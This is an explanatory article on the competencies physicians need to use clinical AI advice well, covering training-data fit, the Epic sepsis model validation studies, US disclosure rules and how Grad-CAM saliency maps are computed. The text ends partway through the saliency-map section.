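# What Physicians Need to Know to Use AI Advice Well: Training Data, Explanations and Calibrated Trust

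## What are the three competencies, and who asks physicians to have them?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in data about a patient and returns a finding, a probability or a recommendation. Some of it reads images, some estimates risk from laboratory values and vital signs, and the newest kind answers questions in ordinary prose. It is accurate enough to be useful but still makes harmful errors, and in most settings a physician decides whether to act on its output. Medical educators, professional bodies and legislators have begun to write down what that physician should be able to do. Their lists are long and only partly overlap, but three abilities bear directly on this decision: data fluency, explanation literacy and calibrated trust.

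### One patient, three kinds of advice

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough and two days of breathlessness. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels her chest X-ray "pneumonia", with a confidence of 0.87 and a red patch over the lower right lung. A risk score, which combines measurements from her record into a single probability, puts her chance of needing intensive care within two days at 4 per cent, mainly because her pulse is normal. The physician then pastes her notes into a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce one likely word after another and can answer questions this way. It answers that heart failure is the more likely cause, lists four reasons and cites two papers.

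The physician has to choose a treatment and a bed, and the three outputs conflict. Each has a weakness that the physician could find. The woman was too ill to stand, so the radiographer took the X-ray at the bedside with a portable machine, and the classifier may have learned mostly from patients who stood. The woman takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so her pulse could look normal while she deteriorates. The language model's only information about the X-ray was one sentence in the notes.

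Data fluency is the ability to judge, from a model's training and test data, whether its output is reliable for a given patient. Here it means asking whether the classifier's developers used bedside films and whether the risk score's developers had data on enough patients taking beta-blockers.

Explanation literacy is the ability to say what a model's explanation or confidence figure does and does not show. The red patch marks the part of the film that most influenced the label, but it does not prove that the shadow there is an infection. The figure of 0.87 may or may not mean that 87 in 100 such patients have pneumonia. The four reasons may read well yet have little to do with how the language model arrived at heart failure.

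Calibrated trust is reliance on a model that rises and falls with how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. The physician might accept the classifier's word that there is a shadow, discount the risk score because of the beta-blocker, and treat heart failure as a possibility to check with a blood test and an ultrasound. If she admits the woman to intensive care in spite of the low score, that is an override, a decision to act against a model's recommendation after seeing it. Physicians can go wrong here in two directions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong; algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. A fixed middle level of trust cures neither, because the right amount changes from case to case. (Statisticians use "calibration" for something else, the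 agreement between a model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. That is a property of the model, and a physician can trust a badly calibrated model too much or a well-calibrated one too little.)

### Where a model's error rates come from

All three competencies require a little statistics. In training, a developer gives a program many past cases with the right answers, such as X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. In validation, somebody runs the finished model on cases not used in training and counts the errors. (Engineers also call an earlier tuning step "validation", but medical papers usually mean this test.) In use, the model is applied to patients for whom nobody yet knows the right answers. The validation results apply to these patients only as far as they resemble the patients in the validation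 cases.

Two of those counts appear in almost every study of a diagnostic model. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. The physician at the bedside wants to know how likely a flagged patient is to be ill, which depends on both measures and on prevalence, the share of patients in the setting who have the disease.

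Suppose the classifier has 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and an emergency department runs it on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the flags are false alarms, although the model is "90 per cent accurate" by any ordinary reading. The general rule, with all quantities as fractions, is:

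probability of disease given a flag = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

On a chest ward where 40 per cent of patients have pneumonia, the same classifier's flag is right 86 per cent of the time. In a screening clinic where 2 per cent have it, the flag is right about 16 per cent of the time. Sensitivity and specificity often change between settings too, because severe disease is easier to detect than mild disease, so even this calculation overstates how well a published figure applies elsewhere.

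In WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025), Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, described a real decision involving a false positive. A patient on a ventilator had tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia, and the team was ready to switch to a narrow antibiotic aimed at that bacterium. Abdulnour remembered that the patient had had the same symptoms and the same positive test a few months before, and that treatment for streptococcus had not helped. He wondered whether the test was detecting the old infection. According to the broadcast, false positives occur in only about 3 to 4 per cent of patients, but that average does not apply to a patient with a recent infection.

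Abdulnour put the question to OpenEvidence, a language-model tool that answers medical questions with references. Its answer was that a false positive was possible, and he read the sources it cited before telling the team to keep the antibiotics broad. The patient came off the ventilator, and later tests supported the decision. This is a good example of checking an answer before acting on it, but it is a single success reported by the physician involved, and he had the suspicion before he used the tool. A colleague who had not met the patient before would have had little reason to ask.

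### How many physicians use these tools

The American Medical Association (2026), the main professional body of US physicians, found in its annual survey that 81 per cent of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023. The average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3 over the same period. Many of these uses don't involve clinical advice. The most common are summarising medical research and writing up care, so the 81 per cent includes physicians who only use AI to draft notes. In the same survey, 88 per cent worried about losing skills.

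Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) summarises a study of OpenEvidence's US usage logs from January 2024 to June 2026, which *JAMA* published on 15 October 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. Of the 952,008 people who used the tool in that time, 556,200 were physicians, and they sent 172.1 million queries. In a sample of 38.8 million queries that the researchers classified, 33.1 per cent of the physicians' questions were about treatment and management and 13.9 per cent were about diagnosis.

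That split matters because research on medical AI has long concentrated on diagnosis, where there is usually a right answer to score against. A question about adjusting a dose or handling a complication often has several defensible answers, and a physician may never find out that the one she received was poor. In the logs, physicians also used the tool outside their own fields, at rates from 35 per cent for oncologists and haematologists to 88 per cent for emergency physicians. Some of this probably reflects how the researchers drew the boundaries between fields, since emergency medicine covers every organ. Still, many physicians consult the tool on subjects where they are least equipped to notice a mistake.

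### Who asks for the competencies

Medical educators have produced most of the proposals. Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues (2026), in *What the AI era doctor should know*, searched four databases up to July 2025 for AI competencies proposed for medical students. They found 54 studies from 22 countries, extracted 564 statements from them and sorted these into seven domains: ethics; law and regulation; professionalism; clinical applications; critical appraisal of AI output; research and innovation; and theory and foundations. The domains contain 37 competencies and 170 learning objectives.

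Data fluency is well represented among the 37 competencies. Fourteen studies contributed statements on data science and health data, and 14 on data quality and whether a method fits its purpose. Explanation literacy is nearly absent. Explainability shares one competency with evaluation and error analysis, and three of the 54 studies support that competency. None of the 37 has trust or reliance in its name. Researchers have therefore asked physicians to know about data far more often than to interpret an explanation or decide how much to rely on a model.

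The evidence behind this taxonomy is thin. Of the 54 sources, 24 were editorials or opinion pieces, 36 described competencies that nobody had yet put into practice, and only eight evaluated any outcome in learners. When Hunt and colleagues excluded the opinion pieces, the remaining sources still supported all 37 competencies but no longer supported 33 of the 170 learning objectives, including nine in critical appraisal. The reviewers also agreed only weakly when they screened titles and abstracts (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so another team might have collected a somewhat different set of sources. The review is a reliable guide to what educators recommend, but a medical school can't use it to determine which of the 170 objectives would make a safer physician.

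Russell, Novak and colleagues, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and IBM Watson Health, published one of the earlier frameworks in 2022, *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools by Health Care Professionals*. Many guidelines for responsible health AI had addressed the people who build algorithms, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Researchers Outline AI-Related Clinical Competencies for Health Professionals*, but this framework addressed the clinicians who use them. Proposals have since multiplied without converging. In May 2026, *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* still described a framework tailored to medical professionals as lacking. That September, *What and when*, a Delphi study (a method in which experts vote in rounds until they agree), arrived at seven competencies and 37 learning objectives for medical students, with language models included.

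In the United States, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) is the body best placed to settle on one list. Its project covers students, residents and practising physicians. *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* says the project aims for physicians to share a grounding in core AI concepts, understand the ethical and legal implications, and be able to "effectively use, evaluate, and collaborate around AI technologies". A working group drafted the competencies, with outside comment planned through a modified Delphi process and focus groups, and a final report is due in fall 2026. The AAMC's publication page, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, describes the result as a framework for the skills that learners need for "safe, effective, and responsible AI use". These terms are so broad that a school could satisfy them with a lecture on ethics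 or with a year of supervised practice. The AAMC's *New and Emerging Areas in Medicine Competency Series* says the competencies in the series are "not intended for high-stakes assessment or for purposes of accreditation".

The March 2026 article *AI Competency* divides the development of medical competencies into four steps: listing them, devising training, choosing assessments and setting pass levels. Most of the discussion about AI has focused on the first step.

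Two recent sources deal more directly with bedside decisions. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education*, interviewed 13 experts in Korea and separated what users of AI need from what developers and leaders need. In their framework, users should understand where algorithms fail, examine where the data came from, and set thresholds for what they delegate to AI. The panel was small and leaned towards dentistry, and the researchers call the framework a starting point for others to validate.

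Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter explicitly name calibrated trust in a *JAMA* article of 14 October 2026. According to Politis' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει την Ιατρική*, they want physicians to adjust their trust to the tool, the clinical task and the severity of the possible consequences. Severity affects how sure a physician should be before acting, and so how much checking a recommendation needs, but not how likely the model is to be right. Burk-Rafel and Wachter also warn of "never-skilling", in which young physicians rely on AI so early that they never develop the independent judgement needed to supervise it.

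Professional bodies ask for much the same competencies but use different terms. On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association released a framework for agentic AI, which is software that itself carries out clinical functions such as triage or monitoring. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the association wants clinicians to evaluate performance, safety, clinical benefit, population fit and uncertainty. Evaluating population fit is the same competency as data fluency. The guidance is not binding, and an individual physician will rarely have the documents needed to carry out such a review alone.

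### What legislators ask

Most of the law's demands fall on those who make and deploy the software. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required providers and deployers such as hospitals to take measures so that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, given their training and the setting in which they use the system. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a hospital needs the amended text to know its present duties. Article 14 of the 2024 text covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include much medical-device software. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. This comes close to a legal definition of explanation literacy and calibrated trust, but it only obliges providers to make oversight possible and does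 not ensure that a tired physician can carry it out.

US law has a related test. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the classifier in the emergency department remains a device however good its explanations are. The status of the risk score and the language model depends largely on what counts as reviewing the basis. A physician can open the references listed with an answer, but they may not have produced it, and the law does not require anyone to check whether she can tell.

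### How much of the machinery must a physician understand?

Some people doubt that physicians should be doing this checking at all. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports a *JAMA* viewpoint by University of Pennsylvania researchers, Neal Khosla, who runs the company Curai Health, and the investor Vinod Khosla. They argue that in the cognitive parts of medicine AI alone will probably give better care than physicians alone or physicians working with AI, and that the gap will widen as physicians lose skills. If they are right, most overrides will do harm, and the competency worth teaching is restraint in overriding AI. Their conclusion is a forecast, and two of the writers have a commercial interest in it. It should still be taken seriously, because the case for calibrated trust assumes that physicians can catch enough wrong advice to make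 up for the right advice they reject, and only experiments can show whether they do.

Those who do want a physician in the decision disagree about how well physicians need to understand the technology. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles and found no agreement. Some called for training in core computer science and the technology beneath AI, while others held that a physician need not understand every aspect of a black box (a model whose inner steps nobody can readily follow) as long as someone can validate its results. The searches date from 2023, so the articles largely predate the everyday use of language models. David Cha, a physician and informatics officer at an Ohio health system, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ohio health system spreads AI literacy to physicians* that physicians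 need to know what an algorithm can and cannot do and when it might fail, but don't need coding skills or a degree in machine learning.

The lighter view has a precedent in drugs. Physicians prescribe some medicines whose mechanism is only partly known, because trials have shown that they work. But a trial result holds for people like those in the trial. When a patient differs, a physician uses pharmacology to judge whether the difference matters. Failing kidneys, for example, matter a great deal for a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. A physician who knows only that a model passed its validation has no comparable knowledge to use when a patient is unusual.

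Educators seem drawn to this idea. In Hunt and colleagues' taxonomy, 46 of the 54 studies contributed to the theory and foundations domain, though only seven included knowledge of deep learning and neural networks specifically. Objectives in critical appraisal drew on theory and foundations more than on any other domain. This link reflects how educators write objectives and is not evidence that studying neural networks helps physicians catch more errors.

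In the case of the woman in the emergency department, the physician needed to know that a classifier learns whatever distinguishes films with different labels in its training data, and that this one might have been trained on few films taken at a bedside. Knowing the mathematics of the classifier would not have helped much.

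## How can a physician tell whether a model's training data fit the patient?

A model's output looks the same whether or not the patient resembles the people in its training data. The classifier in the emergency department would have given the bedside film a label and a confidence figure even if its training data had contained no bedside films. To judge the fit, a physician has to know something about whom the developers included, what they counted as disease, how hospitals took the measurements, what has changed since, and which irrelevant clues the data contained.

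### Five ways the data can mislead

Training reduces a model's average error across all its training cases. If a group makes up 2 per cent of them, the model can do badly on that group and still have a low average error. Skin disease is the standard example. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin often looks purple, brown or grey on dark skin, and a classifier trained on few dark-skinned patients has few examples to learn this from.

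Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, report that classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on children's wrist X-rays. Growing wrists have growth plates, strips of cartilage that look like gaps in the bone. The classifiers' specificity collapsed, so they flagged healthy wrists. A mixture of ages in the training data was evidently not enough, so it is more useful to ask how a model performed on children separately than whether its training data included them.

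Training labels cause problems when they record something easier to count than the disease. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes a care-management algorithm that systematically underestimated the health needs of Black patients. The algorithm predicted costs, which its users took as a measure of need. But a patient who gets less care for the same illness also costs less, so a model can predict her costs accurately and still rank her too low for extra help. More data of the same kind would have improved the cost predictions without correcting this error.

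Even a clinical label can depend on which definition researchers choose. No single test diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, so researchers identify cases by applying a rule to the medical record. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one sepsis model on 198,494 hospital encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and scored the same outputs against three such rules. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

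| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

A salesperson could truthfully quote any of the three AUROCs. The highest, under SEP-1, is not the most useful at the bedside. SEP-1 cases are rarer, so at a threshold that balances sensitivity against specificity, only 6.8 per cent of flags were right, compared with 11.4 per cent under Sepsis-3. But Sepsis-3, which the developers used to label the training data, also misses some patients. In practice it counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected is labelled as not having sepsis.

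The inputs can be wrong as well. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through it. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the devices read too high more often in patients with darker skin. A risk score that uses the reading without correction will underestimate the risk for some of these patients. Adding more dark-skinned patients to the training data solves this only if the data also include a more accurate measurement, such as oxygen in arterial blood, or an outcome that reveals the error.

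Missing values are a less obvious version of the same problem. Before running the sepsis model, Dutta and colleagues entered "room air" wherever the record had no value for oxygen delivery. That is a sensible guess, because nurses usually chart oxygen when they start it. But if a nurse has started oxygen and not yet charted it, the model receives a good oxygen level and no sign that the patient needed extra oxygen to reach it.

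Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose a sepsis model learned from ordinary years that fever and fast breathing often mean sepsis. In a bad influenza winter, many patients with those signs will never develop sepsis, so false alarms rise although the software hasn't changed. A new laboratory test or a different mix of patients can have the same effect. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, drawing on work by Finlayson and colleagues, calls shift a fundamental and underappreciated problem because clinicians may not be able to tell when they are using a model outside the conditions in which it was validated. Shift is common in imaging. Toma and Yusupov cite a systematic review in which most radiology algorithms lost at least some performance on outside data, and many lost enough to matter clinically.

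Part of that loss comes from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no medical bearing on the disease. The best-known example is a chest X-ray model that recognises which hospital an image came from. Toma and Yusupov report evidence that pneumonia detectors learned hospital-specific clues, that COVID-19 detectors relied on irrelevant features of the image, and that hip-fracture models used information about the patient and the process of care instead of the fracture.

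Some arithmetic shows why a model would learn this. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 films from a hospital where 40 per cent of patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a clinic where 2 per cent do. The films look different at each site because of the machine, the markers and the image processing. A model that flags every film from the hospital and none from the clinic catches 400 of the 420 cases of pneumonia, a sensitivity of 95 per cent. It correctly leaves unflagged 980 of the 1,580 films without pneumonia, a specificity of 62 per cent. Its AUROC is 0.79 without any information about the lungs. Its AUROC is 0.5 at either site alone, because it gives every film there the same answer. Holding back some of the pooled films for validation wouldn't reveal the problem, since the same clue works on them. Testing each site separately would reveal it, and altering the image to see whether the answer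 changes might too.

The woman's portable X-ray could mislead a classifier in the same way. Hospitals take portable X-rays of their sickest patients, so a model may learn that a portable X-ray suggests pneumonia. Some of the 0.87 might then reflect the use of a portable machine. If portable X-rays were rare in the training data, the figure could be too high or too low. A physician can't use the output to distinguish these possibilities, but the model's results on portable X-rays alone would help.

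### What a flag is worth where the disease is rarer

A model with none of these faults can still mislead physicians where fewer patients are ill, as in the earlier example of the screening clinic. Developers often test models on a set of patients of whom half have the disease, because this measures sensitivity and specificity efficiently. If both are 90 per cent, 90 per cent of the model's flags in that set are correct. The table shows how the same model performs in other settings.

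| Ill patients per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The calculation is easier at the bedside in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. At 20 per cent prevalence, the odds are 1 to 4 before the flag and 9 to 4 after it, which is a probability of 9 in 13, or 69 per cent. The physician can instead convert her own estimate for the patient to odds and multiply by 9. She should be careful if that estimate already uses what the model used. If she suspects pneumonia because she has seen the shadow on the film, multiplying by 9 for the classifier's flag of the same shadow counts that evidence twice.

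### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis prediction is the best example of these limits in a working product. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good) in external validations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies of several Epic tools, including ones for patient deterioration and readmission, and found lower and more variable performance than Epic had reported.

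Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name some likely causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Clinicians who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by following their suspicion, which does not help them. The first version's outcome labels also did not come from clinical criteria.

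Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tracked it across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems while the first version ran silently. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
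| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site and threshold. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at these sites, and between 7 and 14 per cent of its flags were correct. The second version's results also agreed well with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic, the developer, had found in its own tests.

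They held up on average, but an average may not describe the hospital where a physician works. MetroHealth has the best AUROC in the table, yet a flag there is correct less often than in Oregon because sepsis is rarer. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, where the threshold is much higher. A physician who moves between those two hospitals cannot assume that a high score at one is high at the other, even though the product has the same name.

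Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because they vary too much (see the last row of the table). Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, these were nearly a third of all sepsis cases. Clinicians may well recognise many of them without help, but the published sensitivity of 60 per cent applies only to the remaining cases.

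Alert burden also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual alerts. The 13 to 26 per cent refers to whole hospital stays, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, clinicians would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. Suppressing repeat alerts for some hours, as the researchers suggest, reduces interruptions but does not make the model better at identifying which patients will develop sepsis.

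Dutta and colleagues tested the same version at Mass General Brigham, where clinicians did not see the scores. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients, and it was about as high in community hospitals as in academic ones. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they depend on how accurately sepsis was labeled in each group. If clinicians suspected infection less often in one group, the missed cases would be labeled as patients without sepsis, and the AUROC for that group could be misleadingly high.

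The model's performance differed more by how sick the patients were. Emergency visits that ended with the patient going home made up 68 per cent of all encounters. A model can fairly easily give a patient with a sprained ankle a lower sepsis score than one with a failing kidney, and such comparisons raised the overall AUROC to 0.89. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75. A physician deciding about someone ill enough for admission should use this lower figure, even though a brochure would normally give the overall one.

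The two studies give different impressions of how far the model is ahead of clinicians. When Wong and colleagues moved the cutoff back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The studies used different methods, and neither result shows whether alerts led to earlier treatment or fewer deaths.

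According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. A physician reassured by the 2026 results should find out which version her hospital runs.

### Questions to put to a model's documentation

A physician can check for the five limits by asking questions that require no knowledge of machine learning. The answers for Epic's second version come from the two 2026 studies.

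| Question | Answer for the Epic sepsis model, version 2 |
|---|---|
| How many patients like mine were in the test data, and how did the model do on them alone? | AUROC of 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, against 0.89 overall |
| What exactly counted as having the disease? | Sepsis-3, which relies on clinicians having ordered cultures and antibiotics |
| Which inputs matter, and what happens when one is missing or wrong? | Scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count |
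| When and where did the data come from, and has anyone checked since? | At Mass General Brigham, training data from January to May 2023; no decline between March and August 2024 |
| Did anyone test the model at a hospital that supplied no training data? | Not in these studies: every site first tuned or trained it on its own patients |

The last answer limits how useful the others are, because a hospital that installs the model without local tuning can't assume it will perform as well as it did at the sites in these studies. Local tuning also gives each hospital its own version of the model, and each version needs its own test. Given the prevalence example, a physician can also ask how common the disease was in the test data and what share of flags would be right at the local rate of disease.

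A physician cannot go through this list for every patient, but a hospital can do it once before installation and give her a short note on the patients for whom the model performs poorly, such as those without a blood count. Toma and Yusupov propose automating part of the work with a second program that warns when a patient differs greatly from the training population. That program could detect an unusual age or combination of laboratory values. It would not detect wrong labels in the training data, because a patient can look typical and still belong to a group whose illness was recorded wrongly.

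### Who has to provide the answers

Most of these answers are public only if researchers publish them. Dutta and colleagues note that full details of how Epic developed its second sepsis model are available to Epic's customers. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source for Epic's own validation results.

For a short time, US rules required more. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the federal certification standards for electronic health records, and its HTI-1 rule covered predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software. More than 96 per cent of US hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label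 comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including who built and paid for it, its intended population, its training data, its validation, its known risks and the plan for monitoring it. These attributes nearly match the questions in the table above, though a developer could describe its data in general terms and leave out the results for a particular group.

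ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the source attributes requirement effective 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* says the rule also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Contracts with customers, nondiscrimination law and, for some products, FDA rules continue to apply. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, and Nonalgorithmic considers nondiscrimination law the only federal protection left for those tools.

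ONC mainly argued that clinicians rarely opened the documentation during care. It also cited the cost of compliance and said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the disclosures unchanged. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that other hospital and clinician groups objected that the change would leave health care providers to vet AI themselves. It adds that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6.

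ONC is probably right about bedside use, since no one with a deteriorating patient will read 31 fields about a sepsis alert. But low use by clinicians is weak evidence about the documentation's value to the committee that decides whether to buy the tool, as some commenters who opposed the change pointed out. The committee can give physicians the two or three facts they need, though it now has to obtain them by contract. A large health system can refuse to buy without them, while a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and often fewer people who could check the answers.

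### When the training data are secret

The training data of language models are harder to check. Takahashi (2025), in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, notes that developers treat their choice of training data as proprietary. Many medical models were trained on published papers, clinical guidelines and MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. Takahashi wants physicians to demand that vendors disclose the data's origin and the tool's performance figures before it reaches the clinic. But a company that builds a medical product on another company's language model may not know where the data came from.

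The five limits also apply to language models, with some changes. A language model may reproduce a guideline word for word, but the trials behind the guideline may have excluded patients over 80. Its basic training rewards likely text, which is a poor proxy for correct medical advice. It has only the patient details the physician types, so it lacks anything she omits, as with the woman whose X-ray was described to the model in one sentence. Its answers can also become outdated when a guideline changes, unless the tool searches current sources.

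Training data may also give a distorted picture of how often diseases occur, because medical journals publish case reports about unusual patients. Takahashi warns that language models may rank a rare disease that closely matches the symptoms above a common one that partly matches them. The warning is based on models that are now old, so a physician should test whether it still applies to the tool she uses.

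If a test case was in the training data, a model may take a shortcut and recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. Takahashi cites a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, did significantly worse on unpublished clinical cases than on published ones. Newer models may show a smaller gap, but as long as a company keeps its training data secret, nobody outside it can rule out that the data included a published case. A high score on a well-known set of examination questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on new cases. Even if the model had not seen the questions before, the score would be little guide to how well it handles messy notes.

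Even if the company does not reveal its training data, a hospital can ask for test results, broken down by patient group, on cases that were unpublished when training ended. It can also ask whether the tests used tidy written cases or real notes, and for the dates of the sources the tool searches. It can require notice whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, because earlier results may not apply to the new one.

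The hospital can also run its own test on past cases with known outcomes, if it protects the patients' privacy. A small test leaves much uncertainty about the error rate. If a tool makes no serious errors in 100 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If only ten of those patients had kidney failure, the rate for such patients could be as high as 26 per cent.

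## What does a saliency map show, and what does it leave out?

The red patch on the woman's X-ray is a saliency map, an overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, the hope is that physicians can see whether a model relies on the same areas of the film as they do or on irrelevant ones. Several methods produce these maps, and they can mark different areas for the same film and label.

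### How software turns a score into a red patch

An image classifier computes a score for each diagnosis, then converts the scores into probabilities. The simplest saliency map uses the gradient of a score at each pixel, which is the change in the score divided by a very small change in that pixel's brightness. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score from 2.00 to 2.03, the gradient at that pixel is 3. The software calculates the gradient for every pixel and gives the largest values the strongest colour.

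A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its gradients are just the weights, so its map would be the same for every patient. The maps of real networks do vary between patients, but they have a related fault called saturation. If a shadow is so dense that brightening it slightly no longer changes the score, its gradient is near zero even though the diagnosis depended on the shadow.

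Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that is still very common in medical imaging. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass many small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer in five steps:

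1. Choose a diagnosis and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results, cell by cell.
4. Set negative values to zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

In symbols, y is the score for the diagnosis, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells:

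weight of map k: αₖ = (1/Z) × the sum over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

value in cell (i, j): the larger of 0 and Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

Suppose the grid has four cells and the network has two feature maps. Map A has a 1 at the top left and zeros elsewhere. Its gradients are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is their average, 0.5. Map B has a 2 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, and its gradients average −0.3.

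| Cell | Map A × 0.5 | Map B × (−0.3) | Sum | Value in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

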